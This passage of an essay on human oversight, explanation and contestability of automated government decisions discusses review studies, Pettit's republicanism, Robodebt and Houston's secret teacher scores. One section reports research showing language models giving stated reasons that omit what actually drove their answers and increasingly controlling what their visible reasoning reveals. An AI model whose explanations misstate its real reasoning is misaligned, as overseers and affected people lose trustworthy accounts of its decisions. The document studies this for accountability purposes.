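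In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who favored neither the algorithm nor predictions that matched the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory risk model.

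These results suggest that people are not especially prone to follow a computer's advice, but the results are weaker evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, since people can follow bad advice from an expert too. The participants also had the conflicting information in front of them, while a reviewer with 11 minutes might have to find it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. One system was built to be fair and the other discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own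 prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

A reviewer can hardly be expected to spot discrimination in a single file, because there may be a good reason for ranking a particular woman below a particular man. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases. Choosing a fair model therefore reduced discrimination more in this study than having people review an unfair model's rankings.

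Reviewers also miss many single mistakes, although these should be easier to catch. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent and the others about 85 per cent, although all had taken a course on using AI. The sample is small, but the doctors were assigned at random, and they should be fairly good reviewers of cases in their own field.

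Some human reviewers do catch a system's errors in practice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answered calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information that the faulty score did not reflect.

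### Whether review legitimises bad systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that governments should stop relying on human review as a safeguard. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend such review, and argues from the evidence that people cannot do what most of these policies ask. If that is right, the policies do more harm than good, because they let a government adopt a risky system it could not defend on its merits by promising that a person will check the results. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

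Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of review works. The public or its representatives could then examine this evidence and refuse permission.

Others answer that review fails when it lacks the conditions it needs, and that these conditions can be specified. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four: the reviewer must have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on their judgment, and suitable intentions. The call staff in Allegheny County seem to have met all four. At 11 minutes a claim, the benefits reviewers would lack access to the relevant facts. They might also lack the power to change what happens if managers marked them down for every payment they released.

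This reply overlaps with Green's position, since both sides accept that review can work in some settings. They differ mainly over who has to prove that it does. It seems fair to put that burden on the agency, because it saves money by giving reviewers too little time.

Parliament could check whether reviewers are rubber-stamping flags without judging any claims itself. At threshold A, 16,000 of the 45,400 flagged claims are wrong. If the reviewers uphold 90 per cent of the flags, at least 24,860 of the 40,860 upheld flags must be on sound claims. The agency would need to audit a random sample carefully to estimate the 16,000, but that is a much smaller job than repeating every review. It could also test the reviewers by adding claims it already knows to be sound to their pile. Airports similarly test baggage inspectors by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their screens.

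### Whether authority requires explanation

All this assumes that an agency should be able to explain its decisions. Someone who cares only about results might accept a system that nobody can explain if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over others is normally permissible only if the right people hold it and use it by proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out that these conditions are met, which is possible only if the powerful can explain how they decide, including how their software contributes. On this view, the explanation is owed to the community as a whole, so an agency could owe it even if no claimant ever complained.

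Kate Vredenburgh starts from the individual. *The Right to Explanation* (2022) holds that people subject to institutions they can't easily leave have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". A claimant who knows the rules can plan around them, for example by keeping payslips, and can show afterwards that the agency got something wrong. Without an explanation the claimant can do neither, and a correct decision does not make up for this, because the next one may be wrong. (How claimants can use an explanation in an appeal is a matter for contestability.)

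Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy*, adopt a theory on which an official's decision is legitimate only if it serves the aims of the democratic lawmaker and rests on reasons that fit those aims and that the public can access. A machine-learning model decides by statistical association, which need not supply any such reason. They don't conclude that agencies must avoid these models altogether. Much depends on whether the model replaces decisions that were reasoned and accessible, and on whether people around it still give reasons.

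Suppose the benefits model gives higher scores to claims that arrive after midnight because more of those were wrong in past years. The agency can give this explanation truthfully and the public can understand it, but the time of day has no bearing on whether someone qualifies for the benefit, and a nurse who works late shifts can do little with the information.

The agency might reply that the model only chooses which claims to check. Customs officers search travellers at random, and nobody expects them to explain why they picked a particular suitcase. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the demand. But random searches spread the inconvenience evenly, while the model would repeatedly stop the nurse's payments. The agency could defend this only by showing that the extra accuracy is worth the burden on people who work at night. That would be the kind of explanation Lazar wants,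 and because it concerns the policy, the agency could give it without tracing the model's arithmetic.

### Human reasons are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues object that people ask more of algorithms than of officials. Judges are expected to give reasons for their decisions, but not to explain the brain processes that produced them. Psychologists have long known that the reasons people give for their actions can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

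If officials are like the shoppers, the reason in a decision letter may have little to do with why the person who signed it made the decision. Courts tolerate this because the stated reason also commits the agency. An official who refuses a claim because the applicant has savings of £20,000 has to refuse others with the same savings, and anyone can check the bank statement. The reason can be good even if the official refused the claim because of a bad mood.

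That defence works for a model's reasons too, provided that the agency adopts them and applies them consistently. But it only addresses whether a decision was justified. Someone who suspects that an official is prejudiced, or that a model has learned to penalise foreign names, wants to know what caused the decision, and a good justification can hide that. An auditor can test a model for such bias by running the same claim through it a thousand times with a different name each time, which would not work with a judge because the judge would remember the claim.

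### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models are tempting tools for writing decision letters because they readily explain their outputs. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output. To test this, they usually introduce a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it even when it was wrong. They almost never mentioned the pattern. Planted cues like this one cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

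Later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the problem remains. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked.

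Another approach is to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition using a different method from the one it used to add.

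Tracing a whole decision like this has proved difficult. In his *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A benefits agency with a smaller budget and no access to the model's internals shouldn't expect to do better.

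For some outputs, it does not matter how the model reached its result. A proof that a computer can check line by line, for example, is valid however the model found it. But when a letter stops someone's benefits, the claimant may have a right to know what the decision was based on. An agency that uses a model to draft such letters should check the reasons in the draft against the file, and should not rely on them as an account of how the model reached its result.

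The agency can separately test what causes the model to flag claims. It could take 10,000 flagged claims, change only the postcode in each, and run them again. If 1,500 of them drop below the threshold, postcode affects which claims are flagged, and letters that never mention it are incomplete. The test requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, but auditors must be allowed to run the model as often as they like. The agency needs to get that permission into the contract before it buys the system, since a vendor whose product is under suspicion has little reason to grant it later.

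## Contestability in the republican tradition

Contestability, the third criterion, lets the people affected by a decision challenge it themselves. A parliamentary committee or an audit office can make the benefits agency explain itself, but a claimant whose money has stopped usually can't get either to take up the case. The fullest argument for contestability comes from republicanism, a tradition that began with admirers of the Roman Republic and is unrelated to the American party. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived it in the 1990s.

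### The kind master

Republicans think people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in their basic choices, such as where to live, what to say and whom to work for. They call this freedom as non-domination. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave whose master never interfered would be free. Republicans think that is absurd, because the slave can travel, trade and marry only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

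In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) offer a rough "eyeball test" for whether people have enough protection: they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A nineteenth-century wife with a gentle husband failed the test because the law left her dependent on his staying gentle.

The argument applies to governments too. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, after the colonists complained. At the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding them. Many colonists were furious, even though their complaint had succeeded. Pettit quotes Richard Price, who supported them and wrote that people under a master's power "cannot be denominated free, however equitably and kindly they may be treated". A body that grants every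 reasonable request may still be a master if it could as easily have refused them all.

Some philosophers doubt that freedom is the right word for what the slave lacks. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could crush everyone nearby but prefers to live alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the neighbours without making them less free. Kramer and Ian Carter also argue that the ordinary idea of freedom can explain what is wrong with slavery, because a slave who is insolent will probably lose other options later. Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* recounts Skinner's reply that even if nobody ever stops the slave from doing anything, the slave never knows what might happen and so plays safe.

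The case for contestability can hold however this dispute is resolved. Pettit notes that non-domination may be worth having whether or not it defines freedom, and a claimant who lives on benefits has good reason to want more protection than the agency's goodwill.

### Authors and editors

Pettit distinguishes two ways citizens can control a government. They have authorial control when they choose who governs, and so indirectly write the laws. They have editorial control when they challenge what the government does, much as an editor sends back an article that someone else wrote.

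In *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2004) treats democracy as a way of giving power to public reasons, the considerations that people in a society recognise as relevant to its decisions, rather than to the will of the people as a single agent. A democratic government may make the mistake of overlooking a policy that those reasons support, or of adopting one that they don't. Elections help with the first mistake, because parties look for popular policies to win votes. They help less with bad policies that hurt only a few people, and contestation is meant to address these.

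A benefits agency might, for example, count money that a claimant holds in trust for a disabled brother as the claimant's own savings. Hardly anyone will change their vote over this rule, but a single claimant who challenges it at a tribunal may be able to show that it serves no purpose anyone would defend.

### Three conditions on influence

*On the People's Terms* (Pettit 2012) makes editorial control part of a general account of how citizens can live under a state without being at its mercy. Its chapter *Democratic influence* requires citizens' influence over the state to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

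Influence is individualized if every citizen has an equal share in it. This rules out a system in which the same people lose every time. Suppose 30 per cent of a region's people speak a minority language and vote for their own party, and the other parties never form a coalition with it. Everyone has one vote, but the minority could be out of power for fifty years. The benefits agency could then close the only offices whose staff speak the minority's language, and no governing party would lose a seat.

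Pettit's remedy is to let individuals contest decisions. One claimant with a good argument can win a legal challenge without the allies needed to win a vote. IEET's summary of Pettit's later work adds constitutional protection against discrimination, public-interest organisations that speak for the minority, and equality commissioners and ombudsmen to hear complaints. However, not every permanent minority deserves to win. Members of the Ku Klux Klan also lose elections regularly, but a fair tribunal would reject a complaint that their policies are not enacted.

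Influence is unconditioned if it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, including the government's. The American colonists lacked unconditioned influence because Parliament listened to them only by choice. Claimants would also lack it if their appeals went to a panel that the agency had set up voluntarily and could close at any time. Even if the panel decided every appeal correctly, the agency could abolish it if it began losing too many.

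To be efficacious, the influence must be strong enough to leave officials little room to impose their own will. Suppose a tribunal finds an agency's rule on trust money unlawful and orders the agency to pay the claimant. The agency pays, then applies the same rule to the next thousand people. The few who appeal win, but the agency keeps applying the rule to everyone else. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) is more concerned with distortion higher up, where private lobbies and the pressure to win elections can weaken the public's influence. He would insulate the channels of influence from both.

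### Citizens disposed to resist

A tribunal protects claimants from the agency, but a government could abolish the tribunal. A higher court might prevent this, but the government could then attack the court. Each added institution would itself need protection, so Pettit ultimately relies on the citizens. They must be disposed to resist a government that attacks the means of controlling it, and the government must want to avoid provoking them. Lovett and Pettit quote the 2012 book, which calls such citizens "resistance-prone" and such a government "resistance-averse".

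Resistance can mean voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in extreme cases, revolution. Pettit thinks that citizens who oppose the laws of a legitimate state should do so within the system. This can include breaking a law in public and accepting the punishment, which challenges the law without denying the state's right to enforce it.

The disposition has to exist before anyone needs it. According to Lovett and Pettit, it requires a widely shared expectation that others will back those who protest against an abuse. This expectation may fail where the authorities intimidate protesters or where citizens are too comfortable to care. It is stronger where civic groups watch the government and where people remember and celebrate earlier successful protests, which give them a plan to follow.

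Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that, oddly, a state could meet Pettit's conditions for control without holding elections if it accurately discovered everyone's political preferences, followed a fair procedure for turning them into policy, and had citizens who would resist if it stopped. Simpson suggests that search histories and social media posts might one day replace voting. Pettit might not be so troubled by the absence of elections, since he cites ancient Athens, which filled most offices by lottery and held hardly any elections, as a model of democracy (Pettit 2024).

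In practice, governments can remove contestability in small steps. Crowds might come out to defend a supreme court, but they are unlikely to protest when a ministry cuts the time for appealing a benefits decision from thirty days to seven, even though this could prevent more challenges than an attack on the court would. Resistance therefore depends heavily on the few people who read the regulations and can explain to everyone else why they matter.

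### The tough-luck test

No system of control can remove all official discretion, so Pettit (2019) proposed a test for whether citizens have restricted it enough. Every state makes decisions that some people hate. People resent harm that comes from another person's will, but they can't sensibly resent a natural accident, even if they curse it. If citizens properly control the state, those who lose from its decisions have no reason to resent them and can treat them as tough luck.

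One of Pettit's examples is a zoning decision that lowers house values in a neighbourhood. Suppose a town council decides to put a bus depot at the end of Mill Street. Houses there were worth £250,000 and lose 10 per cent, so each owner is £25,000 worse off.

In one version of the story, the council published its criteria in advance, compared five sites, and wrote to everyone on Mill Street three months before the vote. The residents objected that the council had underestimated the noise. An independent inspector heard them, ordered a new noise study, and found that Mill Street was still the best site. The owners still lose £25,000, but they can call it tough luck, because the reasons for the decision would have counted equally against any other street and the residents had a real chance to defeat the decision.

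In the other version, the depot, the street and the loss are the same, but the council dropped a sixth site from its list without explanation. That site was next to the homes of several party donors. The council held a hearing for residents only after councillors had privately agreed how to vote, and no one outside the council could overturn the result. These residents have good reason to feel resentful, even if Mill Street was the best site, because the council could have chosen it regardless of its merits.

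The test is whether people have reason to feel resentment, not whether they feel it. A homeowner in the fair town may be bitter for years, while one in the unfair town who never hears about the donors may accept the decision. For Pettit, being under someone's power is an objective condition that people can fail to notice. He also applies the test mainly to the system as a whole. An unfair decision is illegitimate, but the state that made it may still be legitimate if such breaches are isolated and a court can correct them.

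Repeated losses for the same group can be evidence of something other than bad luck. Suppose the town has four districts and places five unwelcome facilities over twenty years. If each district were equally likely to get each one, the chance of all five going to the same district would be 1 in 256. Planners don't choose sites at random, and cheap land may explain the pattern. But residents of a district that got all five would be right to demand the explanation, and "it is where people complain least" would fail the test.

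### Who has the last word

Many of the bodies that hear challenges are unelected. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued against letting judges strike down laws. He assumes a society with working democratic institutions, whose members mostly care about rights but disagree in good faith about what rights require. If judges have the power to settle these disagreements, they will disagree too, and they will decide by majority vote, as the justices did when they split five to four in *Cook*. Waldron sees no good reason to prefer a majority of nine judges to a majority of legislators elected by millions of people.

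Richard Bellamy's *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) is harder for Pettit to dismiss because Bellamy is also a republican. Bellamy thinks parties competing for votes under majority rule already give citizens an equal say and force politicians to listen to their opponents. Judges who can overrule the result then look rather like the kind master, since they may use their power well but ordinary citizens can't make them do so.

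In the 2024 lecture handout, Pettit admits that checks on elected government can look like sidelining the people in favour of an elite, and that one has to explain how anybody controls an unelected court. Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) offers one reply, which is that taking some decisions away from politicians conflicts with democracy only if democracy means only elections. Doing so fits well with a democracy that also includes editorial control.

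IEET's summary describes two kinds of representative. Responsive representatives follow the wishes of those who chose them. Indicative ones are people likely to decide as the public would, even though nobody instructs them. To give the public control over unelected commissions, Pettit would appoint indicative representatives to them, including lay members, give the commissions narrow briefs, and make them publish reports and answer questions from elected politicians. The summary doubts that appointments would be so high-minded in practice, and mentions that party politics sometimes dominates them in Ireland.

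Pettit could also deny that anyone has the last word. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) argues against the old view that every state needs one supreme body. Final authority can belong to the whole system of voters, legislature, courts and commissions, just as Oxford University is made up of its colleges and is not a separate place to visit. This works as long as another part of the system can reopen each body's decisions. It is less convincing where only a constitutional amendment, which may be practically impossible, could reverse a court.

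The objection is much weaker for delegated institutions. Waldron objects to the power to strike down legislation, and in his 2006 article he expressly leaves aside judicial review of what officials do. When a tribunal overrules the benefits agency, one unelected body corrects another, usually by holding it to a law that elected representatives passed. If Parliament dislikes the tribunal's reading, it can change the law.

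### The coalition that could always form

Simpson claims that citizens strong enough to control the state must also dominate one another. Republicans hold that even a kind master dominates his slaves, so they can't reply that the citizens mean well.

Simpson makes the argument with an example of three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two, being kind, refuse to help. The slave depends on the goodwill of the two kind masters, since either could join the first. Now suppose all three are kind. Two masters would have to change their minds to endanger the slave, instead of one, but the slave still depends on their goodwill and would still be wise to flatter them.

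Simpson gives the real-world example of a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who takes water from a well that higher castes use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. If everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, the Dalit can drink without being attacked. But only the villagers' convictions prevent an attack, and on Pettit's theory convictions don't count as protection.

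A republican might answer that domination requires a single person or organisation that can interfere at will, and that none of the three kind masters can do so alone. Simpson replies that no citizen can control the state alone either, so republicans already rely on powers that people have only together. For example, holidaymakers on a beach share such a power if they can rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, though none of them could do so alone.

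Lovett and Pettit accept that shared powers are real but, like Ingham and Lovett, deny that every possible group has them. For example, a woman who jogs past the homes of 100 people, any two of whom could overpower her, has no reason to placate all 4,950 possible pairs. Two neighbours who wanted to attack her could do it together only if each knew that the other wanted to, and they had an obvious plan for where and when to meet. Sounding out the neighbours would be risky, since most would be horrified. Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable" team for a group that lacks only the wish to act, and say that only capable teams dominate.

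They contrast the jogger with a Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers orders the Black customer out, the rest will help. The white customers are a capable team and dominate the Black customer even when nobody gives the order. Citizens who are ready to resist their government are also a capable team for that purpose, but the norms that unite them against abuses of power would probably lead them to oppose anyone who tried to raise a mob.

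The reply shows that republican freedom is possible, which Simpson had denied. It also costs something. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave of three kind masters may have good reason to fear them, since three people can easily find out what the others want and make a plan. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will become able to interfere, and not to any present domination. A slave might find the distinction hard to appreciate. And if norms are what stop a mob from forming, people's safety rests partly on their neighbours' convictions after all. Simpson draws this moral, that no institution can make civic virtue unnecessary, and it seems right even if republican freedom is possible. (Simpson continued the exchange in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).)

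### Money, time and the agenda

A right to object is worth more to people who can afford to use it. Suppose an appeal costs a claimant £200 in lost wages and travel, and has an even chance of recovering £300. The expected recovery is £150, less than the cost, so it makes sense to give up, although half of such claimants would have won. A company with £300,000 at stake and the same odds would appeal even if it cost £100,000. An agency that wants to avoid appeals will therefore learn to err against small claimants rather than large companies.

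Evidence from local planning suggests that contestation can in practice favour people who are already advantaged. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick matched people who spoke at planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts to voter records. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-standing residents and homeowners, and they overwhelmingly opposed new housing. The people who might have lived in that housing were mostly not there to answer the objections.

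Republicans disagree about how much has to change. White (2014) holds that a republican democracy needs robust institutions against oligarchy, which White considers a constant danger in capitalist societies. Pettit proposes limits on political donations and perhaps public funding for candidates, which would reduce the influence of the rich over elections but would not help the claimant with the £200 appeal. Free appeals, legal aid and ombudsmen would help that claimant more. Roman citizens could take a complaint about an official to one of ten tribunes, whose role Pettit compares to an ombudsman's. When one person wins an appeal, an agency could also correct its decisions for everyone else affected, so that people who can't afford to appeal benefit too.

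Even if appeals were free and easy, citizens would still be reacting to other people's proposals. Suppose residents want their local benefits office open for 25 hours a week, and the agency would prefer as few as possible. The agency offers five hours and says the office will close if residents reject the plan. Residents who can only accept or reject it will accept, because five hours is better than none, so the agency gets nearly everything it wants despite their veto.

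Pettit can answer that elections, not contestation, are meant to set the agenda. Dzoba thinks this leaves elected legislators with far more power over outcomes than ordinary citizens have. Dzoba would lower the social and economic barriers to holding office, and give citizens institutional means to check legislators and affect the laws more directly. The gap is wider for an agency than for a legislature, because voters have even less influence over what an agency works on.

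Some legal systems let people challenge an agency for doing nothing. American law allows anyone with an interest to petition a federal agency to make a rule. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the agency had not given a lawful reason for refusing. The ruling put regulation of these gases on the agenda, but the process took eight years and the resources of several states.

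### What a challenge needs

To contest a decision, people need notice, reasons, standing, an impartial judge and a remedy. The residents of Mill Street needed notice because they could not oppose a depot they had not heard of. Without the council's reasons, they would have had to guess that the noise estimate was what they should challenge.

Standing is the right to bring a challenge. Homeowners usually have it in planning disputes, but people who want to move to the town may not. Four of the nine justices in *Massachusetts v. EPA* would have dismissed the case because they thought the challengers lacked standing.

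The judge has to be impartial, which the council could not be about its own decision, and has to understand the dispute well enough to recognise a good objection. The inspector could order a new noise study and read the result. Finally, there has to be a remedy. If the inspector had agreed with the residents but could only write the council a critical letter, the depot would still have gone ahead.

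## Contesting automated decisions

Automation affects all five things a challenge needs and can help with most of them. A computer can notify people the moment it stops a payment. A program with fixed rules can print the whole calculation behind each decision, and because it applies the same rules to everyone, one successful challenge can reveal a mistake in thousands of other cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have done all of this but did hardly any of it. For about four years it demanded money from welfare recipients based on an unlawful calculation, while members of an independent tribunal kept rejecting it.

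### How averaging produced debts

Australians' benefit payments depend on their earnings in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings throughout the year, and the Department of Human Services used to compare these reports with employers' annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

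In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. Catherine Holmes, the retired judge who led the later Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in her overview (Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023) that the system prompted recipients to account for the mismatch online. If they did not answer, could not explain it or confirmed the annual figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then used the average as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

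Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. She reports her income accurately. But her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she seems to owe A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the total to A$6,435.

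The calculation involved no trade secret and no model too complex to follow, and anyone who can divide by 26 can find the mistake, so opening up the software would have revealed very little. Officials concealed the legal problem. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and ministers heard in February 2015 that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

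### Notice and reasons

Many recipients never got proper notice. The debts went back years, so the department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the rest could expect the system to average their income. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

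People who responded had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping payslips for only six months. Some people correctly confirmed their annual pay online without being warned that the system would average it. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

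The system had already calculated a figure for every fortnight, so the notices could have listed these figures at almost no cost. The student would have seen A$1,000 next to fortnights in which she had no job and would have known exactly what to dispute.

### Houston's secret scores

From 2011, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. The district used the scores to decide which teachers were ineffective, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of those teachers. Teachers knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score, but they could not check whether the score was right.

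The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go ahead. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available, and that it did not check the scores itself. The union's expert had also failed to reproduce them, despite having much better access to the code than teachers had. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score on its own, because it would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that a teacher could be sure their score was right only by checking the data behind every teacher's score.

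Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith thought the teachers were in an even worse position, since scientists agree on how to detect cocaine in urine but not on how to measure good teaching. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy was for the district to give up the policy.

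Smith also held that teachers had standing to sue before the district fired them, because a realistic threat of dismissal was enough for them to seek an order against future use of the scores. But he rejected the union's argument that the scores measured teaching too badly for the district to use them at all, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Teachers could still contest whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

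Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district and the union settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The Houston teachers had lacked access to the calculation. Robodebt's victims could have been given theirs on one sheet of paper, and many of them persuaded a judge that it was wrong.

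### A tribunal the department could ignore

Under Robodebt, recipients had standing to appeal because the debts were in their own names, and they could do so at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned income averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports Holmes's finding that, in those 114 decisions, the tribunal did not consider the legal rules that might make averaging unlawful.

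Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department specific questions of law, but in its written reply the department skipped two of them and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year, and in September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Still, a tribunal member whose job depends on the government has less job security than an impartial judge should have.

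The department did not appeal against any of these rulings. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, but an appeal would probably have led to a public hearing. In May 2018 one internal recommendation against appealing warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department corrected the debts of people who won and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not tell later applicants, or the tribunal members who heard their cases, about the rulings it had lost.

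The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that an official who managed the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read a key ruling. She explained that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The number of decisions does not excuse the omission. A single method had produced the Robodebt cases, so one careful reading of Carney's ruling would have covered most of them.

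Other institutions could have stopped the scheme without waiting for an appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017 and asked about the 2014 legal advice. Officials falsely replied that the department had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report that April found that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited the report as proof of this for years. The Ombudsman had relied on answers from the department it was investigating, just as ministers had relied on the Post Office when they asked about Horizon.

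The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It called both officials corrupt and cleared four other people. The Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors because the officials' key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

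### How the scheme ended

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, government lawyers advised that income averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the recipient's debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, rather than defend averaging in court and get a ruling. Giving a complainant relief can therefore protect the practice they complained about. But the department also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone, and the second case, *Amato*, ended with a court declaration to the same effect.

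The whole package of measures to which Robodebt belonged was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It led instead to these sums:

| Year | What the government agreed to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| 2020 | Debts written off | A$1,751 million |
| 2021 | First class action settlement | A$112 million |
| 2026 | Second class action settlement | A$475 million |

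The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the 2021 settlement was for interest and included legal costs. The claimants' lawyers challenged it in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the claimants had not had. The court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which makes the average share A$3,800.

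The judge who approved the 2021 settlement said the government could have avoided this hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing to a court for a final ruling (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*). The tribunal made about 545 decisions in all for or against averaging, roughly one for every 700 people who later got a refund.

### Winning an appeal without moving the threshold

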